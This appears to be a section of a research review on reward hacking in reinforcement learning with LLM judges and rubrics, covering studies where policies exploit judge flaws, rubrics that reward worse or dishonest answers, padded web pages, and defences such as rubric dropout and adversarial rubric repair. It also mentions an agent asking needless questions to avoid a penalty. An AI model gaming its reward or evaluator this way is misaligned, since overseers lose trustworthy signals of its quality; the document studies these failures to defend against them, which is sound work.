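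Developers may be able to predict which of a judge's flaws a policy will exploit first. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems. The seven judges they tested compared the policy's answers with reference answers instead of using rubrics, and a rule-based checker outside the reward determined which answers were right. Before training, the researchers estimated how often the policy produced each known kind of fake answer and how often the judge accepted it, then multiplied the two rates to get a measure called exposure.

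The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but was the pattern the judge accepted most often in only six. Auditing only the judge is therefore not enough, because a serious flaw may matter little if the policy almost never triggers it. However, Lyu and colleagues had put the fake answers into the policy's earlier training data to make them common enough to study, so the results don't show how often exploitation happens in ordinary training.

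Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which fits the way group-based training calculates advantages. If only one of eight attempts earns a reward, its advantage is about 2.6, compared with about 0.6 for each rewarded attempt when six succeed. On a hard problem, a fake answer may be the only one the judge accepts, so training reinforces it strongly.

### When the rubric leaves something out

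A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer if the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this by having their panel of models compare the medical policy's answers from before and after training with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the original policy on 78.4% when it didn't.

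Training raised the panel's rating for completeness by 1.07 points on a scale from 1 to 7, but lowered its ratings for factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Language-model judges often favour longer answers, so that bias can't explain why the panel preferred the shorter answers from before training.

The rubrics' weighting is a likely explanation for the decline. About 90% of the weight went to things an answer should include, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of "include" criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The researchers did not retrain a policy with rebalanced rubrics, so they have not established that the weighting caused the decline. They also ran each setup only once.

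A rubric can also require something that no honest answer could provide. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collects 169 questions that call for a conclusion the supplied evidence can't support. One calls for an exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the evidence gives no such number. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", treating an absence of trials as proof of no effect. An answer designed to exploit the rubric scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

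The researchers had 11 models write rubrics for 150 of the questions. Claude Opus 5 then tried to exploit each rubric, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its answers, and Claude Opus 5 checked them against a list of permitted and prohibited claims. An attack succeeded if its answer scored at least as high as an honest one but violated that list. The success rate ranged from 8% against Opus 5's rubrics to 26% against GPT-5.4-mini's.

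These rates depend heavily on the checker. One set of 45 attacks on difficult questions succeeded 33.3% of the time with Opus 5 as the checker, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Qin and colleagues did not train a policy, so they showed that exploitable rubrics exist but not how often a policy would learn to exploit them in training.

A coding agent faces a similar problem when a user reports a bug that does not exist. The agent should explain that no change is needed, but a rubric written from the bug report alone might award points only for edits.

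### Web pages that kept getting longer

A web page can run without errors and pass its tests but look bad or have a menu that won't open. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team therefore used judges with checklists averaging 25.9 items, covering functions, content, layout and other qualities. The team first tested judges that worked from the code and screenshots.

These judges ranked eight models much as people did, with a correlation of 0.81 to 0.91, and different judge models produced almost the same order. But they agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons between pages, a figure that depends on how the team counted ties. Reinforcement learning relies on scores for individual attempts, so a judge that ranks models well can still be a poor source of reward.

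As rewards, these judges led the policy to pad its pages with styling code and JavaScript. The judge that avoided this problem, by operating the page as well, works in three steps:

1. A planning model reads the task and the page's structure, then writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form.
2. A program carries out the actions in a real browser and records what happens.
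3. A judge model scores frames from the recording, together with the source code, against the checklist.

Test scores were also higher with this judge as the reward. The judge still read the code, so the improvement probably came from the added evidence of what the page did. But because the planner chooses all the actions in advance, a policy could learn to make the most likely clicks work and neglect the rest of the page.

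The team also fine-tuned a version of Qwen-Plus on examples that the judge had picked as the best of four attempts. After fine-tuning, the model's score rose from 78 to 84 on an internal benchmark with human evaluators and from 1509 to 1545 on an automated one. The team didn't compare it with a version fine-tuned on examples that another judge picked, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from having the judge operate the pages.

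### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tried to prevent this by ignoring a random share of the criteria at each step. It scored all 16 attempts at a question on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stayed comparable.

The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3 on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. They used a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on separate benchmarks. Without dropout, the largest model's medical score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its score from the training judge kept rising to 72%.

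The table gives scores from the stronger judge. "Late" means the average over steps 400 to 600, and the last column is for runs that dropped about half the criteria.

| Model and subject | Peak, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2% | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| 8B, science | 67.5% | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9% | 23.2% | 26.2% |
| 4B, science | 63.2% | 41.6% | 43.7% |
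| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8% | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3% | 34.4% | 37.8% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In every row, stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a better model than continuing with dropout. It is hard to know when to stop because the training judge's score keeps rising. Scoring with the stronger judge can identify the peak, but that judge costs at least 20 times as much per token.

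Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They show the policy the rubric and have it write answers, then measure how likely the policy would be to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. In their four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

Some of the gains from dropout may also be due to chance. Yang, Guo and colleagues trained the 4B medical model twice with the same dropout settings, and its late scores were 26.2% and 23.1%. Only the first run, which appears in the table, beat the run without dropout, by three points. The seven-point gain for the 8B model in science is more convincing, although it also comes from a single run.

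Dropout is less effective when several criteria reward the same thing. If three criteria reward a tidy summary and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. The researchers also tried dropping similar criteria together, which raised late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. However, the largest gain depends on which of the repeated 4B medical runs are compared, and in the earlier pair, dropping similar criteria together did 1.1 points worse.

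### Repairing rubrics before training

Developers can also look for gaps in a rubric before a policy exploits them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to write a bad answer that meets every criterion. If a second model confirms that the answer has a serious defect, a third revises the rubric to catch it. This process runs for up to seven rounds. In one example, a rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The revised rubric checks the continent too.

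The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where the better one was known. Across nine test sets, rubrics written in one step picked the better answer 70.1% of the time on average, compared with 77.1% for repaired rubrics. The gains were smaller on the two coding sets, at 3.4 and 2.7 points. The first of these sets appears to contain only 73 pairs, so its gain amounts to two or three pairs.

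Having the attacking model write out a bad answer seems to matter. When it only described possible defects, accuracy was 71.7%, little better than with no repair.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues then used the rubrics to train three small models on 2,000 general chat requests. Repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. With them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had a length-adjusted win rate of 24.3% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 18.2% for one-step rubrics and 22.8% for the best competing method. The adjustment makes it less likely that the gain came from longer answers. But the researchers did not track a stronger judge's score during training, so the results are only indirect evidence that repair prevents reward hacking.

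### Applying the results to long coding trajectories

Of these training experiments, only the web-page work involved a coding agent. In most of the experiments, the judge read a single written answer. A coding trajectory is much longer, so a judge has far more chances to miss something. But a trajectory also contains evidence that a medical answer lacks. For example, if an agent writes that all the tests pass, the judge can check the test program's output, which the agent did not write.

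The rubrics may also have different faults. The medical rubrics mostly rewarded adding content, while the OpenHands rubric mostly lists things an agent should not do. A policy trained against such a list might avoid visible faults by doing less work. For example, it could give up after two failed attempts because the rubric counts three as a loop. Composer avoided a penalty in a similar way, by asking needless questions.

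Unlike a judge that reads written criteria, the OpenHands critic learned to predict labels produced by another model, so it resembles the proxy reward models that Gao and colleagues studied. Their results suggest that an agent could train for longer against a larger critic trained on more data before quality falls, but nobody has measured when this happens with a coding critic.

In coding, unlike in medical advice, developers can combine the critic with tests, as Shum and colleagues did, so that failing code never outscores passing code. A policy could still exploit the critic's errors about qualities that tests don't measure, such as readability.
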